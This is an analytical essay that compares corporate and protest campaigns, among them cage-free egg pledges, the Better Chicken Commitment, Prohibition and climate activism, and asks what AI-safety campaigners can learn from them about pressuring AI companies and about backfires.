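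Birhane and colleagues look to campaigns against the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries for ways to resist industry influence. They recommend giving a wider range of people a say in policy, publishing contacts between officials and companies, setting binding rules on conflicts of interest and protecting academic research from industry money. They recommend public campaigns that combine protest, lawsuits, lobbying and economic pressure where companies already have too much influence over officials.

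They also concede that such efforts have "often fallen short of meaningfully countering corporate power", which is more candid than most arguments that borrow from tobacco control. But they do not compare the efforts that fell short with the ones that worked. One success they cite is the campaign that persuaded the American government in 2021 to support waiving patents on COVID-19 vaccines. The waiver that governments agreed in 2022 was much narrower than campaigners had wanted, so the campaign succeeded only if its goal was to change the American government's position.

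Public health researchers often say that makers of alcohol, junk food and other harmful products follow a "playbook" that the tobacco industry invented. Christopher Snowdon (2025) of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, objects to this line of research in *The Corporate Playbook*. He points to a list of 35 studies of such industries, none of which included a control group of harmless industries. Researchers have since found the same tactics among makers of medicines and baby formula. Snowdon concludes that almost any industry would lobby, fund research and build coalitions if campaigners threatened it.

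Snowdon adds that health campaigners do the same. In describing how the pressure group Action on Smoking and Health won England's 2007 ban on smoking in public places, its staff wrote of lobbying ministers, commissioning research, threatening employers with legal action and splitting pubs from the tobacco companies. He matches these to five of the six tactics on a standard list of tobacco industry tactics.

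Snowdon is right that a study of harmful industries alone cannot show which tactics are peculiar to them, just as observing that successful executives brush their teeth does not show what sets them apart. But his own comparison is looser than he suggests because it matches tactics by broad labels. "Commissioning research", for example, covers both a charity that pays for a survey and a company that hides a study showing that its product kills. He accepts that tobacco executives suppressed evidence and that this was the real scandal, so his criticism does not rule out a narrower idea of the playbook.

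The missing control group also matters less when the question is whether the tactics work. Even if harmless companies lobby as much as tobacco companies do, lobbying may still have delayed tobacco regulation by decades. A researcher could test this by comparing bills that companies fought hard with similar bills they left alone. Snowdon comes close to this point when he complains that playbook research cannot explain why industry wins some fights and loses others, since industry uses the same tactics in all of them.

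His objection applies to the study of AI companies too, because Birhane and colleagues did not code articles about any other industry. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common kind of influence they found was ignoring or stretching laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. News reports about banks or carmakers might contain just as much of this, even though it sounds more serious than ordinary lobbying. Coding a random sample of Reuters articles about those industries by the same rules would show whether they do.

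## Cage-free egg campaigns and the demands companies resisted

Over about twenty years, animal advocates persuaded thousands of food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and many companies kept the promise. Many of the same groups then tried the same methods to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat, with much worse results. Some AI campaigners want to put similar pressure on AI companies, and they will probably expect too much from it if they study only the egg campaigns.

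### How a corporate campaign works

A corporate campaign usually starts with a large company that sells to the public, such as a supermarket or restaurant chain. Farmers rarely give up cages unless their customers insist, and a chain buys from many farms at once and has a reputation to lose. In its evidence review *Better for Animals*, Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to work best where a few retailers dominate the market, the public already cares about the issue, and the demand is simple and easy to check. Part of that list is based on theory and expert opinion, because most of the research concerns hens in the United States.

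Advocates normally approach a company in private first. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a guide for campaigners, advises them to point out that competitors have already pledged and to offer help in finding suppliers. If the company refuses, advocates turn to petitions, protests, shareholder resolutions and bad publicity. They may also press its business partners, a method known as secondary targeting. Compassion in World Farming tends to work closely with industry, while The Humane League is more willing to confront it. But Aaron Ross of The Humane League came to think that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming". The targets of some early animal-rights campaigns had also learned from them how to resist.

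A useful pledge names a product, a standard and a date. The date often reflects campaign pressure, or a year other companies chose, more than a plan for changing suppliers. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of 6.57 years to carry out their cage-free pledges. That average presumably covers only companies that finished, so a typical pledge takes longer.

Advocates then check company reports, ask suppliers and publish rankings. When a company misses its deadline, advocates may agree to a new timetable or start campaigning again. Ahold Delhaize, which owns several American supermarket chains, put off its 2025 deadline and, after another campaign, promised to go cage-free by 2032. Faunalytics counts this as a success, though the new deadline is seven years later than the original.

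### What happened to the hens

Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) reports that over 3,400 companies had promised to use only cage-free eggs. The share of hens outside cages had risen from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe. By May 2026 the American share was 48%, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026). The worldwide share is still only about 16%.

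Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the campaigns and commissioned the history from Shane Hamilton of the University of York. The figures on hens come from official statistics, so this arrangement gives little reason to doubt them. But a funder has an obvious motive to commission a history of something that worked. The summary credits pragmatism, professional staff, corporate campaigns and cooperation between groups. The campaign for meat chickens had all of these. The summary cites that campaign's standard as evidence that such standards "can drive industry-wide change", six months before eight British companies abandoned it.

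Laws explain some of the change. The European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012, though it still allows larger ones, and 11 American states restrict the production or sale of eggs from caged hens. There is also fairly good evidence that the campaigns mattered. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that many large companies pledged soon after a campaign targeted them, that some announced their pledges jointly with advocates, and that new pledges stopped when campaigns paused.

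A study of 44 countries over 13 years found that, controlling for legislation, each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept outside cages. At that rate, about 1,000 pledges would account for the whole 36-point rise in the United States. The true effect may be smaller, because companies may be more willing to pledge where farmers are already giving up cages.

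The funder's share of the credit is even harder to estimate. In *Cage free in the US*, a forum discussion, one participant estimated after five minutes' thought that effective altruist funding was more than 85% responsible for the global change, while acknowledging that campaigners might have found other donors. But many of the American pledges came before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016.

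### Pledges made, due and kept

The total of 3,400 includes every company that made a promise, even those that have not kept it. In September 2025 Animal Charity Evaluators counted over 2,750 pledges and found that companies had carried out about 1,400 of them. One company can make several pledges, so there should be more pledges than companies, but here there are fewer, so the two sources must be using different lists or rules.

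Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported campaigners' August 2025 announcement that companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by 2024. But another 1,116 pledges were due at the end of 2025. That September, companies had fulfilled 16% of these and were reporting no progress on 58%. By February 2026, according to Faunalytics, companies had kept 64% of all pledges due by 2025.

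Companies must have kept only about a third of the pledges due in 2025 itself for the combined rate to fall from 92% to 64%. This estimate counts each of the roughly 1,150 companies with earlier deadlines as one pledge. Companies that chose early deadlines probably found the change easiest, so their record was a poor guide to the rest. The rates also give small café chains the same weight as the largest egg buyers, so they would overstate the benefit to hens if those buyers were the slowest to change.

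In *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, Ohlemeier (2026) reports The Humane League's assessment of American food manufacturers. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's had kept their cage-free promises, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed the deadline and removed the policy. The gaps between promises and practice are wider in Asia. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), the hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, but none in Greater China did.

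Campaigners praised Unilever and other companies in August 2025. In 2026 The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* listed Unilever as one of six global brands that were "walking away from their cage-free commitments". Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it has given up its worldwide target.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

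Most chickens raised for meat are bred to grow so fast that they often suffer from lameness and heart disease. In 2016 and 2017 advocates drew up the Better Chicken Commitment, which commits companies that sign it to more space, better surroundings, more humane slaughter, independent checks and slower-growing breeds. Abeyesinghe, Stanley and colleagues report that 104 companies in Britain promised to meet it by 2026. No large-scale change of breed had followed, and the researchers interviewed people in the poultry industry about why.

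The table compares the two campaigns, using figures from Faunalytics for February 2026.

| | Cage-free eggs | Better Chicken Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges due by 2025 that companies kept, worldwide | 64% | 6% |
| The same in Europe | 70% | 35% |
| The same outside Europe | 38–62%, depending on the region | 1% in North America |
| Extra cost of production | 8–19% or more | 6–22% |
| What a company must change | Housing | Space, surroundings, slaughter, breed and checks |

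Most chicken pledges fall due in 2026 or later, so the 6% is an early result. Campaigners have since had setbacks. In February 2026, eight businesses that run 18 restaurant brands in Britain, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, left the commitment. They joined an industry forum that allows fast-growing breeds (Ellichipuram, 2026). KFC's British branch had signed in 2019, and the next year a campaigner called it "a shining example of leadership", according to Foodservice Footprint's *The battle for the future of chicken welfare*. In July 2026, the sandwich chain Pret faced protests for delaying its own promise on breeds (Retail Gazette, *Pret faces fresh protest over welfare pledge*, 2026).

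Several of the largest British supermarkets, including Tesco and Sainsbury's, never signed the commitment. In 2023, 96% of the 32,000 Co-op members who voted supported it, but the directors refused because of the cost, according to Compassion in Food Business' *If you're not addressing breed change for broiler chickens* (2023).

After the withdrawals, The Humane League UK revised its count of pledges affecting Britain to 110. A success rate calculated from an updated list like this leaves out the companies that quit, which is survivorship bias. If 6 of 100 companies comply and 20 others then withdraw, the rate rises from 6% to 7.5%, even though no more chickens have benefited.

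Chickens have still benefited. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, report that about 80% of British production now allows no more than 30 kg of chicken per square metre, down from the 38 kg that was normal in 2017. About 95% of the birds have natural light and objects such as perches or straw bales, which hardly any had before. But slower-growing breeds have risen only from 4–5% of birds to around 10%, and Foodservice Footprint puts them at 5%. A researcher would call the campaign a failure if judging it by whether companies did everything they promised, but a partial success if judging it by whether the birds live better, though Britain kills about 200 million more of them a year than it did in 2017.

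### Whether cost explains the difference

The two campaigns are a good matched comparison because their tactics were nearly the same. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, who work for The Humane League UK, admit that the group should have been more cautious about using its cage-free work as a "like-for-like template". The most obvious explanation for the different results is that the chicken demand cost companies more.

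The production costs in the table do not prove this, because the ranges overlap. But companies care about their total bill, which also depends on how much they buy. Eggs are one ingredient among many for most food companies, while chicken is most of what KFC sells. Slower-growing birds also spend longer in the shed, so farmers need more sheds to produce the same amount of meat. The forum's members cite an estimate that changing breeds across Europe would cut production by 44%, although the estimate comes from the poultry producers' trade body.

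The cost to one company also depends on what the others do. KFC buys only about 3% of Britain's chicken. According to Poultry News, it blamed its failure to meet the 2026 deadline on a shortage of slower-growing birds, and said the shortage existed because supermarkets had not switched. An AI company that agreed to slow down alone would face a similar problem, since its rivals could carry on.

Comparing the parts of the chicken commitment supports the cost explanation better than comparing chickens with eggs, because the product, the companies and the campaigners are the same. Companies made the easier changes but mostly refused to change breeds. Nando's had met four of the six British criteria and nearly met a fifth when it left the commitment, according to Compassion in World Farming's *Tell Nando's to stop serving Frankenchickens*. Some supermarkets that had never signed also gave their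 chickens more space, which suggests that the price of a change mattered more than whether a company had promised to make it.

However, the demands differed in more than cost. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates point out that campaigners had been attacking cages since the 1960s, that European egg boxes have had to show how farmers keep their hens since 2004, and that the chicken industry is larger and better organised. The public also knows less about breeds. In their group's survey of 754 people, 83% said that chicken welfare mattered when they shopped, but only 37% said they had heard of the problem with fast-growing birds. The costliest demand was therefore also one of the hardest to explain, so it is impossible to separate the effect of cost from the effect of public understanding in these cases.

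Selling slower-growing breeds is commercially possible. Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket, increased their share of its chicken from 14% to 100% in a year. Faunalytics reports that the Dutch industry already meets a stricter standard, which observers attribute to cooperation along the whole supply chain. But Waitrose's customers can afford to pay more, and critics of the commitment say that restaurants, unlike supermarkets, cannot offer several grades of chicken at different prices.

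### Harris's proposal and Johnston's rule

Jamie Harris's 2023 proposal for AI campaigns relied heavily on the example of the cage-free egg campaigns. Harris saw a gap between research groups that advise on AI policy and volunteer groups such as PauseAI, which protest. Animal advocates had filled a similar gap in their own movement with professional organisations that kept up the pressure on particular companies, starting with friendly meetings and turning to bad publicity if those failed. AI safety groups had money but few experienced campaigners, so Harris suggested that they pay animal charities to lend them some.

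The strongest evidence was that companies had kept 88% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. Both this figure and the later one of 92% covered the companies with the earliest deadlines. Harris did not discuss the Better Chicken Commitment, for which most deadlines were still to come. Other examples came from movements that had disrupted a supply or changed a company's behaviour, such as opponents of the death penalty who cut off the supply of drugs used in executions. These examples showed that the method could work in more than one field, but because they were all successes, they could not show how often it works.

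Tyler Johnston, who had just left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore similar work on AI, replied that a company's decision is mostly a financial one. It gives in if

expected cost of resisting the campaign ≥ expected cost of conceding.

Johnston called this an oversimplification based on personal experience. Executives sometimes want to do the right thing, and neither cost is easy to estimate.

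Suppose a restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs and cage-free eggs cost 15% more. Conceding would cost it $1.5 million a year, so it should concede if it expects the campaign to cost it $2 million a year in lost profit and staff time. Now suppose the chain sells mainly chicken, spends $200 million a year on it, and faces the same 15% increase. Conceding would cost $30 million a year, and the same campaign would fail. Companies can therefore react very differently to two demands even if the percentage increases in production costs overlap.

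Johnston's main worry was that AI companies might face no upper limit on the cost of conceding. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $500 million a month in profit, and campaigners demand a three-month delay for safety tests. The company would lose $1.5 billion in profit, plus an expected $2 billion if it sees a 10% chance that a rival will use the delay to take customers worth $20 billion. A campaign that costs the company $50 million would be 70 times too small to outweigh that $3.5 billion, but it could easily win a demand to publish safety results if doing so cost $5 million.

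Harris answered that disrupting a company's business may be easier than changing its policy, and that the race between AI companies could help campaigners. If delay is so expensive, a campaign that might cause even a short one is a serious threat. In the invented example, a month's delay costs about $1.2 billion if the cost rises in proportion to time. A campaign with a 30% chance of causing that delay would cost the company an expected $350 million or so. The company might adopt a fairly expensive safeguard to avoid that loss, but agreeing to wait three months would cost it ten times as much.

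A few weeks later Johnston accepted that competition increases both sides of the calculation. The answer works best for campaigners who can impose a delay themselves, because they don't need the company to agree. Harris's example of execution drugs is less encouraging than it looks, because prisons were a tiny market for the drug makers, who could concede without losing much.

Another commenter thought AI companies should be easier to persuade than food companies because AI executives' own lives were at risk. That risk gives executives a reason to want everyone to stop, but much less reason to stop alone if they expect their rivals to continue.

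Johnston also expected AI companies to prefer vague promises, as food companies do. Campaigners for chickens raised for meat did not know which breeds were best, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier later approved. Johnston wanted AI companies to make a similar promise to run tests chosen by a trusted body. But companies have resisted the breed requirement more than any other part of the chicken commitment, so campaigners may find it easy to win a promise whose cost is unknown but hard to enforce it.

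### What campaigns have won from AI companies

Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that runs campaigns aimed at AI companies. Much of its work resembles enforcing egg pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish plans for managing severe risks by February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by then, and in May it missed its own deadline for a final version. The Midas Project publicised the lapse, and xAI published the plan that August, though it may have done so anyway.

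Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report and published one some weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. The protest cannot have caused Google to publish the report, which was already out, but the protest may have made Google more careful about later models.

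OpenAI made a larger concession in May 2025, when it dropped a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. Former employees and many nonprofits had campaigned against the plan. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over the change, and OpenAI said it had consulted both offices before deciding. The campaigners probably helped by giving those officials arguments and public support, which is different from pressuring a company by damaging its brand.

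None of these companies agreed to delay a model. This fits Johnston's rule, since publishing a document hurts a company far less than losing time to a rival. The evidence is weak, however, because these are a few well-publicised cases, and campaigns that companies ignored are harder to find. State bills that require similar documents will also make it harder to tell what campaigners achieved. The lawsuit that four nonprofits filed against five AI companies in November 2026 is closer to the disruption Harris had in mind, because a court could order a halt even if the companies didn't agree.

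## Campaigns that made their cause harder to win

Some campaigns leave their cause worse off than if nobody had campaigned, because they strengthen its opponents, lead to laws against protest or turn a popular demand into a partisan one. The campaign for the Better Chicken Commitment, by contrast, fell short of its goals but did not leave the birds worse off.

A fall in support after a protest does not prove that the protest did harm. Suppose 50% of people in a town favour a new law, campaigners block the roads, and support drops to 45%. If support stays at 50% in similar towns without a blockade, the blockade probably reduced support by five points. If support also drops to 45% in those towns, the blockade probably made no difference. If it drops to 40% there, the blockade probably helped, although local campaigners may remember it as a disaster. Anger among opponents is also weak evidence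 of harm, because winning campaigns make people angry too.

People can cherry-pick backfires as well as successes. Someone who dislikes protest can list the campaigns that ended badly and leave out those that used the same tactics and did no harm. The targets of a campaign also have a motive to tell protesters that they are hurting their own cause. *Explaining the Joke*, a post by a PauseAI volunteer, collects several predictions that AI activism will backfire, for example by using up political capital before a crisis or making its supporters look alarmist. Each prediction is plausible, but people can invent a plausible mechanism for a backfire as easily as for a victory.

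### Targets that learned to resist

In 1976 Henry Spira, a New York teacher, began a campaign against experiments on the sexual behaviour of cats at the American Museum of Natural History, and the museum ended them the following year. In 1987 a group called Trans-Species Unlimited campaigned against research at Cornell's medical college that addicted cats to barbiturates. Cornell gave protesters the impression that the work would stop, then tried to continue it, and the researcher eventually gave up a large federal grant. The group then targeted New York University, where a scientist was giving drugs to monkeys. The university defended the work, and it continued.

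Jasper and Poulsen (1993), in *Fighting back*, compared the three campaigns and attributed their different results partly to weaknesses the institutions already had, such as unpopular practices and internal factions, and partly to whether the institutions avoided blunders. A growing countermovement among supporters of animal research also helped later targets respond well. Jasper and Poulsen concluded that a growing movement encourages its opponents to organise, so many movements may become less successful as they become larger and more visible.

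This comparison is useful because it includes a defeat and the campaigns were alike in many ways. But campaigners may also win less often over time because they choose the weakest targets first, much as the companies that found it easiest to switch to cage-free eggs set the earliest deadlines. To show that the targets learned, a researcher would need evidence that New York University changed its plans because of what had happened at Cornell. Even if they did learn, the movement had stopped two sets of experiments and failed to stop only one.

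The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, did lasting damage to its cause. From 1999, activists pressed the company's banks, insurers and customers to abandon it, and many did. Activists seldom used violence against people, but some damaged property and intimidated employees at their homes. In 2005 Parliament created new offences to protect animal research companies and their suppliers, and in 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. Courts in both countries jailed the campaign's leaders, and the company survived. The new laws also applied to later campaigners, including any who had disapproved of the intimidation.

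It is harder to tell whether AI campaigners have provoked their own opposition. Leading the Future, the network of political funds that supports the AI industry, campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules on AI or limits on data centres. But most industries lobby when they face regulation, as Snowdon argued about tobacco, so investors might have set up the network even if PauseAI had never existed.

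Countermobilisation can also backfire. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that Brockman decided not to give the full amount after an intense backlash. The network still had tens of millions of dollars to spend on the 2026 elections.

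AI companies are also watching their critics. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on one such effort in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Someone had already attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, so a company could have had reasons for such a system other than resisting peaceful campaigns.

### How environmentalism became partisan in America

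Both American parties once supported environmental laws. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, which draws on a longer report about how the issue became partisan, argues that the movement's choice of allies was partly responsible. In its first decades the movement worked mainly on local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles and proposed dams in the Grand Canyon, and local politics often produced alliances across party lines. In the late 1980s it turned to climate change, a global problem, and worked closely with Al Gore and other Democrats. AI Impacts thinks the movement made a mistake by not also seeking rising Republicans as allies.

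The votes in Congress show the change, with one exception.

| Year | Measure | Vote | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Clean Air Act, Senate | 73–0 | All who voted |
| 1990 | Clean Air Act amendments, Senate | 89–11 | Most |
| 1993 | Budget with an energy tax, House | 219–213 | None |
| 1997 | Resolution against a climate treaty like Kyoto, Senate | 95–0 | All who voted |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, with large climate subsidies, Senate | 51–50 | None |

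Public opinion followed a similar course. In 1997 about half of both Republicans and Democrats told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans.

AI Impacts singles out two defeats. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the BTU tax, which taxed energy rather than greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. The Senate dropped it, and Republicans used it against the Democrats who had voted for it in the House. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut emissions but set no limits for developing ones, which senators had already said in a resolution they would not accept. AI Impacts argues that such flawed proposals gave opponents something to unite against. This is convincing for the tax but less so for Kyoto, because Democrats had voted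 for the resolution too, so that defeat shows the harm done by an unpopular treaty rather than by partisanship.

The polls and votes are good evidence that the issue became partisan, but weaker evidence that environmentalists caused this. The parties were moving apart on many other issues in the same years. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks worked to turn Republicans against climate policy, and AI Impacts considers their choices more blameworthy than those of environmentalists. Even so, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted scepticism about climate change in 1995, so campaigners may have had time to find allies at the other think tanks. Environmental policy is less partisan in some European and East Asian democracies, which suggests that the American result was avoidable, but those countries also have different party systems from the United States.

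Climate advocates still won some victories despite partisanship. In 2022, Democrats alone passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate measure Congress had ever approved. Republicans repealed much of it in 2025, which supports AI Impacts' view that policy becomes less stable when only one party wants it.

AI Impacts warns against relying heavily on a single case and says the details of its advice come from the history of one movement. A better test would compare issues whose advocates allied with one party to issues whose advocates worked with both, accounting for how much the parties already disagreed.

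### Prohibition and other victories that did not last

*Explaining the Joke* lists Prohibition alongside the end of slavery, women's suffrage and civil rights as causes where advocacy has worked. The list comes from a summary of an essay by Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. The post says that Prohibition was bad, but that this does not matter because advocates achieved what they intended. They did get the law they wanted, but it was in force for less than fourteen years.

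The Anti-Saloon League, which led the last stage of the campaign, was a highly effective pressure group. It focused on one issue, supported politicians of either party who voted "dry", and worked to defeat those who did not. By the time Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment, about half the states had already banned alcohol. The new federal income tax had made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and the First World War turned people against brewers, many of whom were German Americans. The amendment took effect in January 1920.

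The League then insisted on a strict law, the Volstead Act, which banned drinks with more than 0.5% alcohol, although some supporters of the amendment had expected beer and light wine to remain legal. Smuggling and illegal bars spread. Wealthy opponents financed a campaign for repeal, and a women's organisation for repeal claimed more than a million members. When the Depression came, politicians also wanted the jobs and taxes that a legal alcohol industry would bring. The states ratified the amendment's repeal in December 1933, the only time an amendment to the American constitution has been repealed.

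How badly Prohibition turned out for the temperance movement depends on the outcome measured. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70%. The historian Jack Blocker notes that consumption per person did not return to its level before Prohibition until the 1970s. Judged by consumption, Prohibition might therefore count as a partial success. But national prohibition never again had a serious chance, and most of the states that had gone dry before 1920 also gave up their own bans. The movement might have kept more of those state bans if it had never won the national amendment.

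Finland banned alcohol in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1932. In neighbouring Sweden, voters narrowly rejected a ban in 1922, and the government instead rationed alcohol until 1955. The weaker restriction lasted longer. Limits on where people could smoke also lasted longer than early bans on selling cigarettes. Two rough comparisons cannot establish a rule, and supporters of strict bans could reply that the weaker measures also did less.

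The example still supports the limited claim that a well-organised movement can get a popular and profitable product banned. That may be enough for some AI campaigners. PauseAI wants a halt to allow time for safety research, and a fourteen-year ban would give researchers a good deal of time. Stop AI demands a permanent ban, which would have to last long after the alarm that produced it had faded.

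In *The Paradox of Victory*, Useem and Goldstone (2022) argue that movements often defeat themselves by concentrating on the authority they are directly confronting. They compare two similar student movements that demanded changes in how their universities dealt with race, including changes of personnel. One built support well beyond the activists, and its gains lasted. The other clearly won its immediate fight, but the consequences were mostly the opposite of what it wanted because it had neglected everyone else with influence over the university.

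The University of Missouri shows that setbacks can follow a successful protest. In November 2015 its president and the head of its main campus resigned after a student went on hunger strike over racism and the football team threatened not to play. Two years later the first-year class was about 35% smaller, and the university had cut hundreds of jobs. State legislators had been openly hostile to the protests. Other causes, such as competition for students, may explain some of the decline.

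In Useem and Goldstone's comparison, existing sympathy for the successful movement could explain both its broad support and its lasting gains.

### Radical acts and moderate groups

A radical act may change people's opinions of the group responsible, of moderate groups with the same aim, and of the aim itself. Much of the disagreement about radical flanks arises because researchers measure different opinions among these three.

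In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff had people read about protests that varied in how extreme they were. A reader quoted some of the results in the comments on the post *Explaining the Joke*. In one experiment, support for the movement averaged 3.07 after a moderate protest, 2.60 after an extreme one and 2.62 after a highly extreme one. Identification with the movement, meaning how much of themselves people saw in it, fell from 2.70 to 2.48 to 2.28. The post's writer replied that most of the paper concerned support for the movement rather than for its cause, though an experiment on protests against Donald Trump gave some evidence that the cause suffered too.

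Two of the same psychologists also found that radicals can help moderates. In a 2022 paper, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported experiments about animal rights and climate change with about 2,800 people. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the movement used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates seemed more reasonable by contrast. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect. The two papers are compatible, since people can dislike the radicals and think better of the moderates at the same time. But participants only read about an imaginary group for a few minutes, which is very different from living through months of blockades.

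Evidence from real protests is also divided:

- **Street violence in Barcelona.** A riot broke out in 2016 while pollsters were carrying out a survey, so Muñoz and Anduiza could compare people interviewed before and after it. Support for the 15-M protest movement, which people associated with the rioters, fell by about 12 percentage points. The result concerns the movement's popularity, not its demands.
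- **Just Stop Oil.** In November 2022 the group disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. They found no loss of support for climate policies. A United Nations climate summit took place in the same fortnight, however, and could account for a change that small.
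- **The Los Angeles riot of 1992.** Enos, Kaufman and Sands compared votes on public spending before and after the riot and found that local voters became more supportive of paying for schools. This measures support for a policy, but only in one city.
- **Funding for civil rights groups.** The sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate Black organisations rose in the late 1960s as others became more militant. Donors may have been paying for an alternative to the militants, or responding to the whole movement's growth.

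The Los Angeles result conflicts with the rainfall study of 1960s protests, in which violent protest moved white voters away from the Democrats. The results may differ because local voters in 1992 had seen the conditions behind the riot up close, while most white voters in the 1960s saw riots on television.

A larger comparison gives little support to either side. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied 106 large nonviolent campaigns, some of which had an armed group fighting for the same cause. Armed groups had no consistent direct effect on whether the campaigns succeeded, but they appeared to reduce participation, which made success less likely. Most of the campaigns sought to overthrow governments, and armed rebellion is far more extreme than anything in the climate movement.

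Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand home insulation, shows how a group can fail while its cause advances. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with drawing much more attention to insulation, which moderate groups then used to win policy changes. Energy prices were also rising steeply, which would have made insulation more popular even without the blockades.

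*Explaining the Joke* summarises a different defence of disruption from Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. When people say they support a cause but hate the protesters' methods, Hallam counts this as a success because he thinks only their support for the cause matters. He expects disruption to find the small minority who will join the front line, then force the authorities either to ignore a growing movement or to overreact and win it sympathy. The reader who quoted the experiments replied that people may have supported the cause before the protest, and may support it less afterwards. Testing Hallam's argument would require a survey from before the protest and a count of how many people joined and left the movement.

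None of these studies tested a hunger strike, which AI campaigners have used repeatedly. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported on Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that December. A hunger strike harms the striker rather than the public, so experiments with blocked roads or broken windows may be a poor guide to how people react to one.

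### Whether warnings sped up AI

The most serious claim of a backfire in AI is that warnings about the technology helped speed it up. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused the people who warned of extinction of doing their best to accelerate AI. Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), published in the political magazine Palladium, made the case at more length, and readers debated it on the forum LessWrong.

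Landau-Taylor argues that campaigners inspired software entrepreneurs to found OpenAI and other leading companies by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was possible and immensely powerful. Landau-Taylor predicts that campaigners will repeat the mistake with governments. If they convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, it will "drive research and development for military purposes", as it did with earlier technologies, rather than regulate AI to a halt.

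There is fairly good evidence that early warnings about AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of AI, the year before he helped to found the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early campaigner on AI risk, had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind to find funding. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but his 2015 email, sent before OpenAI existed, shows the same reasoning. *Explaining the Joke*, which supports PauseAI, also accepts that early advocates unintentionally encouraged the race.

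There isn't enough evidence to know how AI would have developed without the warnings. Google was already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, and its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Without OpenAI, other companies would probably still have built such models, but perhaps years later. The warnings also helped safety by drawing in many of the people who now study how to control AI. Nobody has measured the speedup or the safety benefit well enough to compare them.

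Landau-Taylor's prediction about governments has less support. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, and the American government's AI plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. But if campaigners' warnings were drawing officials into the race, the officials keenest to race should be those who took the warnings seriously. Vice-President JD Vance instead told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Rivalry with China and the hope of economic growth are enough to explain his position.

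Most of the replies dealt with other parts of the essay. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* said that people want to slow AI down mainly to gain time for technical research, not for better institutions. Another, on an effective altruism forum, partly agreed with Landau-Taylor but thought that slower progress would give society time to respond to smaller accidents. Both replies defend slowing AI down, but neither shows that warnings help to slow it. *Lessons from the Failed Strategies of AI Movements*, a set of anonymous notes, addresses the effect of warnings more directly, arguing that technology often advances whatever advocates say about it. If that is true, the warnings did little harm, but it also suggests that campaigning against a technology has little effect.

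*Explaining the Joke* argues instead that early advocates went wrong because they thought coordination was impossible and looked for a few powerful people who could be trusted with the technology. On this view, a mass movement would avoid that mistake by addressing the public. The distinction is reasonable, since a voter who learns about superintelligence can't start a company to build it. But a public campaign also reaches investors and generals, and no study has compared how powerful people and the general public responded.

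### The Stop AI lockdown and the attack on Altman's home

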